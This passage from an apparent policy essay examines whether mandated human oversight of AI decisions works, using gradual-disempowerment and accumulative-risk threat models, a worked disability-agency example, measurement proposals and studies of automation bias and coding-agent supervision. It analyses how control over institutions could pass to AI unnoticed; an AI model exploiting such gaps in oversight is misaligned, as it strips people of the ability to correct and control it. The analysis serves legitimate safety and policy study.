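These criticisms mostly concern wrong or unjust decisions, but they also bear on a gradual loss of control, because nominal oversight can hide how much control people have handed to AI. Crick says that a human in the loop can mask "de facto delegation" unless the reviewer can control the system and has the authority to overrule it, and the people affected can contest the result.

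Institutions stop depending on people when people's judgment no longer affects what happens, even if their names remain on the paperwork. If the welfare office reports that officials decided all 200,000 cases, a national count of automated decisions will omit those cases. The statistics Kulveit and colleagues want on AI's share of decisions would then be far too low.

People who are falsely reassured by oversight laws may also stop objecting to the handover of work to AI, even though their objections could have slowed it. Green describes public protests against government algorithms, with signs that read "Families over Algorithms", and he sees oversight policies as a response to such concerns. By the time anyone finds out that the oversight doesn't work, staff may have lost the skills they would need to take the work back. Green warns of "the worst of both worlds", in which a problem persists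 while people believe that regulation has solved it.

But this argument assumes that without overseers people would notice and resist the handover, which is doubtful. Michigan's MIDAS had no overseers, and it still took an audit to reveal how often it was wrong. The Joint Committee found that people may not know when AI has played a part in a decision about them. Oversight also doesn't reassure everyone. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, quotes one critic who calls keeping a human in the loop "procedural theater" and another who calls it a "comforting distraction". Nobody appears to have measured whether oversight laws make voters or legislators less worried about automation.

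Nominal oversight may also leave officials more authority to refuse than Green's evidence suggests. An official who cannot tell that the software has misjudged one family's income might still refuse to cut off districts that voted against the government. But the official would have to see that instruction, and someone who approves one file a minute may see only a long series of denials, each with a plausible reason.

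### Whether better drafting would help

One reply is that these faults come from badly written duties, and legislators can write better ones. The Joint Committee proposed a small change of this kind. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, it wants the government to use its existing powers under UK data protection law to make clear that having a human in the loop is not sufficient, and to give people enough information to challenge automated decisions effectively. The government has yet to commit to this, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, its deadline to respond has passed.

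Crootof and colleagues also advise legislators to state the purpose of involving a person, then regulate the software, staff and organisation together, as they say regulators have done successfully with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest measures that such rules could include. Overseers would record their own decision before seeing the machine's, and would regularly do the work without AI. Employers would plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them, and would not appoint anyone who benefits from an approval. The researchers admit that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to do well only on what is measured. Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

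Green accepts that oversight can improve, but would make agencies prove that it works before they rely on it. Under his alternative, institutional oversight, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must first publish a written justification. This must show that the algorithm suits the decision and that its use does not cross a red line, as many campaigners believe predictive policing does. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, or the algorithm is unreliable, people should make it by default, and the algorithm may assist them only if research shows that it helps. The agency must also test whether people can oversee the algorithm, preferably in experiments with lay people and then with the officials who will use it, and plan how to monitor them afterwards.

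The public or an elected body must then approve the plan before the agency can go ahead. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the City Council's approval, after a public meeting, before using surveillance technology. He suggests that federal agencies use the procedure they already follow to publish draft regulations and answer public comments.

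Green's proposal would fill a gap in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, since it covers whether an agency should hand a decision to an algorithm at all. But where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, Green thinks the agency should mostly automate it, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. His test would therefore allow more automation as algorithms become more reliable. The proposal applies only to government, although he says much of his criticism holds for companies too.

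Green has another doubt, which would remain however the law was drafted. Even overseers who caught every error could not prevent the harm done by an algorithm that is unjust when it works accurately, and their success would make it harder for critics to argue that the agency should not use it. The same applies to a gradual loss of control. If the welfare office's officials catch every planted error, its managers will have better evidence that they can safely hand over the next task to AI.

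## The case that checking each decision misses the overall transfer of power

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose control of the institutions that govern them even if every overseer understood the software, caught all its errors and overruled it when necessary. More time and better training might make nominal oversight real, but overseers would still be checking whether each decision is correct. People's influence over an institution depends largely on how much of its work needs them, which an overseer can't see from any single decision.

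### An agency in which every claim passes

Suppose an agency with harder cases than the welfare office decides 200,000 disability claims a year and employs 400 caseworkers. Each works 1,600 hours a year, so a claim gets 3.2 hours on average, enough to read the medical records, ring a doctor and sometimes visit the claimant. The agency then buys an AI system to do this work and keeps 12 people to review its decisions. They work 19,200 hours a year in total, which leaves 5.76 minutes per claim. Assume, generously, that this is enough time, the software's explanations are clear, and the reviewers correct its few mistakes, so every claimant gets the right decision.

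An auditor who opened any of the 200,000 files would find that a trained person with the authority to refuse had examined the claim. Nothing in the file would lead the auditor to ask about the 388 people who no longer work there. Those people could have refused an order, reported abuse, gone on strike, or learned the work and taught it to others.

Suppose a minister secretly tells the agency to find reasons to reject claims from one region. If each of the 400 caseworkers independently had a 1 per cent chance of telling a journalist, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. With 12 reviewers, it would be about 11 per cent. To match the old agency's 98 per cent, each reviewer would have to be about 28 times as likely to tell a journalist.

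That calculation is crude. Colleagues influence one another, and a reviewer who sees nearly 17,000 claims a year may notice a pattern that a caseworker with 500 would miss. But managers can pick 12 people for their loyalty much more easily than 400.

A strike by the caseworkers would have stopped most payments. If the law requires a person to approve every claim, 12 reviewers could also stop payments, so the oversight duty gives them leverage. But the agency could replace 12 people fairly quickly. A government could also suspend the approval rule, and the software would keep making payments without a reviewer.

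The agency also trains fewer people. If a tenth of the staff are replaced each year, the old agency trained 40 newcomers a year and the new one trains one or two.

### Why the number of people matters

These losses matter because implicit alignment depends on institutions needing people. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who traced responsive government partly to that need. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. These changes depended on the state needing a large part of its population, and did not require officials to review individual decisions well.

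One careful overseer per AI system is a poor substitute for human police and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues describe two limits on a government that relies on human security forces. Individual officers and whole units can refuse orders, and the government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from. An overseer with a stop button preserves some of the power to refuse. But the overseers of a drone force might come from only a few dozen families, so the government has much less reason to worry about how it treats everyone else.

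A large human staff does not guarantee decent government. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that human-run states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They argue that even those states needed people, who kept some influence over them, and that such states eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. This protection is much weaker than officials refusing to carry out abuses, and it may come too late to help the victims.

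The 388 caseworkers may also find other jobs where they are needed, as workers usually have after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply, citing the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, that past machines took over narrow tasks and people could move into more complex ones, but AI could compete with people at nearly all cognitive work. So the example is worrying only if most employers make the same change and few new roles appear.

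Even then, more would have to happen before people lost control permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* describes a sequence in which authority passes to AI, people's meaningful agency erodes, and realistic ways to restore it disappear. It requires separate evidence for each transition. The caseworker example illustrates the first step and gives some reason to expect the second, but it cannot show that the loss would be permanent, because a determined government could retrain caseworkers at some cost.

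### Harm that builds up without a wrong decision

The same drift can occur in several institutions at once. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen while each AI system does what it was told. Suppose a company's AI finds lawful ways to cut its tax bill, a lobbying firm's AI drafts a helpful amendment, and a ministry's AI reports accurately that the amendment would raise growth. Each system's work is good, and its overseer approves it. The company ends up with more money and a more favourable law, and it can use both to obtain another such law.

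This kind of influence predates AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. They expect AI to find such opportunities more effectively than people do. The example shows that power in one area can bring power in another, but also that societies sometimes recover, since tobacco companies eventually faced heavy regulation.

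In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a related account of how small effects could add up. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar in that each emission is minor but the total is dangerous. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, on which an abrupt event, such as the actions of a superintelligent system, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

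Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI systems have flooded public debate with convincing fakes, insecure household devices have given criminals a way into critical infrastructure, and governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and distrust prevents governments from cooperating. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems would have caused this by itself.

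The smaller disruptions Kasirzadeh describes are mostly recognisable harms, such as discrimination, fraud and unlawful surveillance. Overseers who prevent some of them make society a little more resilient, even if none of them can see how the harms combine. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without a recognisable harm or triggering event, so correcting individual decisions does much less to prevent it. Oversight laws therefore look more useful on Kasirzadeh's account, but because their duties apply to each system separately, they still miss the interactions between disruptions that distinguish that account.

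One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but most of those economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be irreversible. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, but leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which warning signs would reveal them.

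### Measuring how much people have handed over

If checking each decision cannot reveal the transfer of power, it has to be detected another way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small losses of human control until they had already given up authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and for studies that track it over time.

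Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, corporate decisions and unsupervised spending, along with the complexity of legislation. They do not say who would collect the figures.

National statistical offices are the obvious bodies to measure AI's share of GDP, and in the United States that job would fall to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), BEA economists who do not speak for the bureau, explain that the tables behind GDP include AI software in the value of software in general and do not show it separately. The bureau could build a satellite account, a supplement to the main figures like those it already publishes on tourism and the digital economy. It would have to define AI production, find the relevant product categories, and use outside data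 to estimate how much of each category is AI.

Even a finished account of this kind would measure the industry that produces AI, not the work that AI does. Highfill and colleagues give the example of a company that pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months and sells the resulting software for $100. In the accounts, $25 of the value goes to the AI supplier and $75 to the company, which pays $55 of that in wages. To extend their example, suppose the company dismisses its programmers, lets the generator do everything for the same fee, and keeps the $55 as profit. The AI supplier's share is still $25, but total wages at the two firms have fallen from $75 to $20. Labour's share of GDP would therefore fall, while AI's share would stay the same.

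Statisticians have made some progress internationally on measuring AI in the economy. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts has an endorsed guidance note on the subject, *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*. According to the UN Statistics Division, around two thirds of respondents to a global consultation considered the issue of medium or high relevance to their economies. They agreed less on whether to list AI as a separate item, partly because it is hard to separate from software and databases. The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimates how much EU member states invest in AI, using patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics. From this work, a government could learn how large its AI sector is, but not how far its economy still depends on people.

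A statistical office could add questions about AI's role in corporate decisions to its business surveys, or a securities regulator could require listed companies to report on it. Asking only whether a firm uses AI doesn't help much, because a firm that uses it to draft letters and a firm that lets it choose suppliers would both answer yes. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) suggests more useful questions about who holds authority inside a firm: whether frontline workers can act on AI recommendations themselves, whether there is a procedure for disagreements between people and AI, and whether workers help decide which tasks AI does. These questions cover how a firm organises its work, so a survey would also need to ask who made the main investment and hiring decisions.

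*Who's in Charge?* (2026), whose authors include Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud from the *Gradual Disempowerment* team, grades conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, by how much control the user keeps. At one end, the user gets help with clarifying goals and keeps full control. In the middle, the user regularly hands over some significant decisions, and at the severe end, many decisions in different areas of life. A similar scale for companies would be more informative than a yes or no, but someone would have to decide how to grade a board that approves every plan its AI proposes. If the board's signature counts as a human decision, the scale fails in the same way as a count of approved files.

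Banks and payment companies are best placed to measure unsupervised AI spending because the money passes through them. Their records identify the account that paid but may not show whether a person approved the purchase, so payments by AI agents would need a marker, and regulators would have to define supervision. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* proposes that a US business survey include an item for "Artificial Intelligence Expenditures". If an AI agent ordered a million dollars of steel, that item would include the company's fee for the agent but not the steel.

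Legislative complexity would be the easiest of the four to collect data on, since statutes are public. A parliamentary library or a university could measure their length, count their cross-references, or test whether readers understand them. Kulveit and colleagues intend complexity as a rough guide to whether people can still follow the law. But laws can become complicated for many reasons, and AI may also help citizens understand them, so an increase would be hard to interpret without a record of how much AI contributed to the drafting.

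It is unclear whether any public body regularly collects figures on corporate decisions or unsupervised spending. Analysts can combine published statistics, as *The Agentic Economy* (2026) does with AI investment, business adoption, robots, energy demand and jobs. The paper does not estimate AI's causal effect on GDP or employment. Such statistics indicate that economic activity is changing, but they don't show who makes which decisions.

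Some useful figures are available without a new survey. The disability agency already knows that human time per claim has fallen from 3.2 hours to 5.76 minutes, a 97 per cent reduction. It also knows how many employees can decide a claim without the software. If public bodies published these two numbers alongside their error rates, the change would be visible within a year.

### Whether overseers could pool what they see

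Overseers who share information might notice a transfer of power that none of them could see alone. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that would each monitor one sector and share data about emerging risks, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole system. Centralised controls on advanced AI development would operate alongside the network to deal with sudden catastrophes.

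If the disability agency's 12 reviewers shared their findings with reviewers in the tax office and the job centres, they might discover that refusals had risen in one region across all three. They might also find that the three offices rely on the same supplier, so one hidden instruction could reach them all. This is a serious reply to the argument that checking decisions one by one misses any larger problem.

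They must share more than decisions, though, because records of decisions don't show that a caseworker is missing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an "over the loop" position, in which people set objectives and review aggregate performance. It says that this approach works at scale but detects harm to individuals late. The approach could also miss the transfer of power entirely, because the agency's aggregate performance is excellent. The network would need figures on staffing, skills and dependence on suppliers as well as on errors.

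The volume of records is another difficulty. A few hundred agencies of this size would produce tens of millions of records a year, so the overseers would need AI to find patterns in them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that any review of AI-run government may depend on more AI. People could check samples of the analysis, but they would again be approving an AI's account of what AI systems had done.

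The network would also need power to act on what it found. A financial regulator that sees risk building up can require banks to hold more capital, but Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act give overseers no collective power to limit how much of an agency's work AI does. Overseers could publish a warning, and a parliament could respond while it still had officials who could carry out a different policy. Nobody has established where the threshold lies, so it is unknown how early the warning would have to come.

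Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* tries to model how long institutions have before a point of no return. In its main equation, an institution's human capacity to contest AI recommendations shrinks each year by 8 per cent multiplied by the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and by a further 9 per cent if the capacity goes unused. An institution that delegates everything and never practises therefore loses 17 per cent a year, leaving less than a sixth of its capacity after a decade. In the simulations, combining formal ways to contest decisions with rules that reserve attention for important problems delays the point of no return from about 18 years to about 25 but does not prevent it.

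These numbers are weak evidence. Sahoo took the rates from studies of outsourcing and skill loss in other settings. The printed equation has no term that would let capacity grow, so the finding that such measures only delay the decline partly follows from the equation's form. The equation also measures delegation by whether decisions receive human deliberation, regardless of how many people deliberate. If the 12 reviewers seriously considered every claim, the disability agency would have delegated nothing by this definition, and the model would predict no loss of capacity.

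## The case that the danger is overstated or the remedy costs too much

Sahoo's model lets an institution's human capacity shrink but never grow. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds a similar fault in the accounts of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh. Jedlička points out that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, and that people in these scenarios rarely notice what is happening and push back.

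Even if the danger is real, requiring a human reviewer may cause delays and mistakes that harm the patients, claimants and borrowers the law is supposed to protect.

### Resistance that the gradual scenarios leave out

Jedlička thinks accounts of a gradual loss of control to AI lean towards technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He describes several social processes that could slow the handover to AI, split it into different paths or reverse it.

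People act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. Customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if a bad business decision caused them.

Such beliefs can lead to organised action. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on AI in 2023. He thinks the skilled professionals AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers were. Psychologists have also found that people often try to win back a freedom they feel someone is taking away, a response called reactance. Jedlička expects some people to react to AI this way and others to grow attached to it, forming rival political camps.

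He also doubts that the handover would look the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting employment, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over deployment, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. Early choices can make such differences last, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did when it settled a dispute over railway track width.

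If Jedlička is right, oversight laws are part of the resistance, so a sceptic who relies on his argument can't easily conclude that Europe should repeal them.

His precedents are also weaker than they look. He accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Screenwriters could strike because studios needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist. Early choices can also make a bad arrangement hard to undo, such as a tax office that can no longer run without its AI supplier.

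Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also warns that although past societies escaped technological traps, another escape is not guaranteed. His argument makes a smooth, unopposed decline seem less likely, but some of the contested futures he describes have much the same outcome.

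### Delegation that people can undo

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* treats disempowerment as permanent only if there is no realistic remedy. Michigan put people back into its fraud decisions after a lawsuit, and other governments could do the same.

The analysis uses two quantities. *H*, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much effective influence people have at a given time. *Q* is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given that some hazardous process is under way. Neither has an agreed scale or a measured value.

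The disability agency that replaced 400 caseworkers with 12 reviewers might have a low *H* and a high *Q*, because parliament could pay to train caseworkers again. Figures on jobs, spending and automated decisions are mostly evidence about *H*. Showing that *Q* is low would require more than evidence of long dependence on AI. Someone would have to explain why retraining, new laws and new suppliers would all fail.

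The objection that losses of control to AI can be reversed is serious, since nobody has shown that any so far is permanent. But reversing one can be possible and still too expensive. Suppose ten insurers each handle 200,000 claims a year, and all replace their caseworkers with software. If one went back to spending 3.2 hours of human work on each claim, at €40 an hour, it would pay about €25.6 million a year more than it did with the software. Its rivals' costs would stay the same, so it couldn't afford to do this alone.

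A government could require all ten to change together, but no such authority exists for humanity as a whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no defined centre of authority and no explicit objectives, and that people could lose the ability to set goals as well as to achieve them. In that case they might still have the means to take decisions back but no longer want to.

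A sceptic can reply that people will own the AI systems. If the systems do what their owners want, shareholders and voters can tell them to stop, and people without wages can live on dividends or on taxes from AI profits. This arrangement works best for people who already own a lot. Someone with a job can survive losing their savings, but someone who lives on savings or state payments depends on others continuing to respect their claim to that money. Owners' wishes may also change. Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the Kulveit paper, grants that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint disappears once AI makes their labour obsolete.

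*Q* therefore depends on when people try to take decisions back. The disability agency could probably rebuild its staff next year. In thirty years this would be much harder, because there would be no former caseworkers to train the new ones and the budget would assume the savings. The sceptics are right that even this would not prove the loss was permanent.

### Control through ordinary institutions

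The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people and organisations to stay in control without drastic new policies. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They predict that as AI takes over tasks, more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. They reject the idea that a person must approve every action, because the person usually ends up approving actions without checking them properly, or the organisation loses out to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, and designs that let people reverse its actions. They expect market forces to drive most of this, because poorly controlled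 AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to reinforce it. They take inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power seriously, but think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

Critics dispute the forecasts behind this view. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, some of these predictions have already proved false or soon will.

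Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about markets has a gap even if their forecasts hold. Customers leave a company whose AI makes expensive mistakes, so the company has a reason to control it. They have no similar reason to leave a company that employs hardly anyone and whose AI works well. Market pressure therefore guards against error, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that make few errors. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and they say they do not know what would follow the world they describe.

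### When a required reviewer makes decisions worse

Suppose the disability agency's software decides 2 per cent of its 200,000 claims wrongly, which is 4,000 claims. The agency's reviewers correct 40 per cent of these errors, or 1,600. They also overturn 1.5 per cent of the 196,000 correct decisions, which adds 2,940 errors. The agency ends up with 5,340 wrong decisions, 1,340 more than if it had let the software decide alone.

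If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers correct a share *c* of those errors and wrongly overturn a share *w* of the correct decisions, review reduces errors only when *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*). With the figures above, reviewers would have to overturn fewer than about 0.8 per cent of correct decisions. If the software improved until it was wrong in only 0.5 per cent of cases, the limit would fall to 0.2 per cent. Reviewers who reduced errors at first could therefore add to them once the software improved, even if they worked as well as before.

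Longer reviews would also delay decisions. The agency's 12 reviewers together get through 1,000 claims a day, 200 days a year. If a new rule doubled the length of each review and the agency hired nobody, they would finish 500 a day. By the end of the year 100,000 people would be waiting for a decision, and a new claimant would wait 200 working days. In a hospital, a similar queue could delay treatment.

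The cost of human review can also fall on the people with the least money. At €40 an hour, a half-hour review costs a lender €20. If the lender expects to earn €15 on a €300 loan, the review makes the loan unprofitable, so the lender will charge more or stop making such loans. A rule meant to protect borrowers would then exclude those who need only a little credit.

All this assumes the software is more accurate in use, which is easy to misjudge. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Before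 an agency could argue that reviewers make things worse, it would need to test its software on its own cases and keep checking it. People would still have to do that checking, though they could work on a sample.

### What the European Commission expected oversight to cost

In the explanatory memorandum to its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that organisations using high-risk systems would spend roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year on the time needed for human oversight, where appropriate. At €40 an hour, that pays for 125 to 200 hours.

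A six-minute review of each of the welfare office's 200,000 applications would take 20,000 hours and cost €800,000, a hundred times the Commission's upper estimate. The Commission was estimating a typical cost, and many high-risk systems handle far fewer cases. But for a large office, its figure makes sense only if overseers monitor the system as a whole and look at few individual files. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a credible concern that rules for high-risk AI are already onerous enough to lead to "runaway bureaucracy". Whether that is true of human oversight depends largely on whether an organisation has to review each case or monitor the system as a whole.

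In their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that a rule needs a stronger justification if it restricts activity because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They write about the misuse of AI, but their tests can apply to oversight duties. These duties do well on the last two tests, since parliaments pass them and they mostly bind the organisations that make the decisions. On the first test, a duty to prevent wrongful refusals of aid addresses harms that have already occurred, while the same duty justified by a future loss of control is precautionary. Legislators who want longer or more frequent reviews to prevent a loss of control would need better evidence than they have now.

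### What a less accurate reviewer is still good for

Requiring a person to make decisions may be worthwhile even if it makes individual decisions slightly worse, because accuracy is only one reason for the requirement. The clearest case is military. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that human control can greatly reduce risk even when it makes a task less efficient, and that it was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war. It asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons would leave room for a person to disobey. It also suggests that countries might want their adversaries to keep weapons under human control, because a fully autonomous arsenal is more dangerous than one run by people they distrust.

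The disability agency's reviewers provide a milder form of the same protection. Suppose they would certainly block a secret order to reject every claim from a region with 20,000 claimants. Because they add 1,340 errors a year, keeping them would reduce the total number of wrong decisions only if such an order would otherwise come at least once every 15 years or so. Many people would keep the reviewers even if such orders were rarer, because a government that punishes a region for its politics does more damage than scattered mistakes that claimants can appeal. But the claimants whom reviewers wrongly turn down would still be harmed.

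The agency could avoid most of the wrongful reversals and most of the queue by separating the two tasks. Reviewers could have the power to halt the software and refuse improper orders, and could check samples of its work, without approving each claim. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to this, and Article 14 of the AI Act mostly allows it, since it requires a stop button but not human approval of every decision. But most of the staff would go too, which would remove the extra cost that gave the agency a reason to automate less.

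## Whether human overseers change what happens

The arguments about accuracy and cost depend on how often a required reviewer changes a decision, and how often the change is an improvement. Researchers have measured this for single decisions, mostly in laboratories and hospitals. The results vary with how good the AI is, what the reviewer can see, and whether the reviewer has time to look. Researchers have far less evidence about how reviewers affect an organisation over several years.

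### Errors that reviewers catch and errors they copy

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) cites an experiment on knee scans as an example of Article 14 failing. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for anterior cruciate ligament tears on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI's diagnosis and confidence on the screen. The order of the two readings was random.

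With the AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, and they read faster. They still made 290 errors in 8,000 assisted readings. In 132 of those errors (45.5 per cent), the clinician had diagnosed the scan correctly alone but got it wrong after seeing the AI's wrong answer. The researchers counted these as automation bias.

The 45.5 per cent is a share of the few errors that remained, so it does not show that oversight collapsed. The AI was wrong in about 9 per cent of the readings, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in two thirds of them. When the AI was right, they reached a wrong diagnosis less than 1 per cent of the time. Compared with letting the AI decide alone, the clinicians removed about ten times as many errors as they added. They did much better than the reviewers in the disability agency example, who caught 40 per cent of the errors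 and did more harm than good.

The experiment does support Bauer on one point. The clinicians had received a warning not to rely completely on the AI, along with examples of its mistakes, yet all 20 whom the researchers later interviewed denied that it had misled them. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and these clinicians knew about the bias but didn't notice it in themselves.

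Reviewers do much worse when researchers deliberately put errors in the AI's advice. Parisien, a surgeon who summarises medical research, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a supposed AI that gave the wrong category for 12 of 40 cases. Where the advice was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and very experienced readers' fell from 82.3 to under 50 per cent. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians. Those who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9 per cent for those whose recommendations had no errors. These physicians had training in AI, which is the remedy Article 26 prescribes.

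Explaining the AI's answer may not help either. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023) reports a randomised study of hospital clinicians from 13 US states. Systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy, and image-based explanations did not reverse the drop.

Planted errors can be more frequent or more misleading than a working system's errors, so these percentages do not predict how a particular office would perform. They do show that a reviewer's success depends on the kind of error. The knee researchers found that the AI did the most harm on scans where it was unsure, and that clinicians sometimes did better without it in those cases. They estimated by simulation that hiding its answer on those scans would cut automation bias by 41.7 per cent. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) have since explored a similar approach in *Auditor models to suppress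 poor artificial intelligence predictions*, withholding predictions that are likely to be poor.

### When a person and an AI do better together

The most comprehensive comparison is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

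People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was 0.27 in tasks where participants chose between fixed options, as someone does when approving or refusing a claim.

The results depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. They suggest that people who are worse at a task are also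 worse at judging when to trust the machine.

This is awkward for oversight duties, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI advised and a person made the final decision, which is the arrangement the law tends to produce. If the pattern holds, a required reviewer improves decisions while the AI is weaker than the reviewer and makes them worse once the AI is stronger. The experiments predate today's models, which are better at many tasks, so reviewers may now make decisions worse more often. A manager who wants to remove reviewers could cite this research.

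The pattern is an average with wide variation, and the knee experiment is an exception. Its AI was more accurate than the average clinician, but the two together were more accurate than either alone, possibly because they tended to make mistakes on different scans.

Experiments may also understate what people can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most gave participants little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. There was tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Explanations of the AI's answer were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.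 Still, a welfare office could cheaply provide such feedback by telling officials how the decisions they approved fared on appeal.

### Supervising an agent

A person reviewing an agent's work has to judge a series of actions, not just one answer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, it made an error that caused an automatic check to fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the other two, it made an error that the check did not reveal. Participants knew the check covered only basic functions.

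Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although part of the difference may be the time it takes to repair code. How much they typed or moved the cursor was little help in telling whether they had found the error. Those who found the errors spent more of their time not typing, probably because they were reading.

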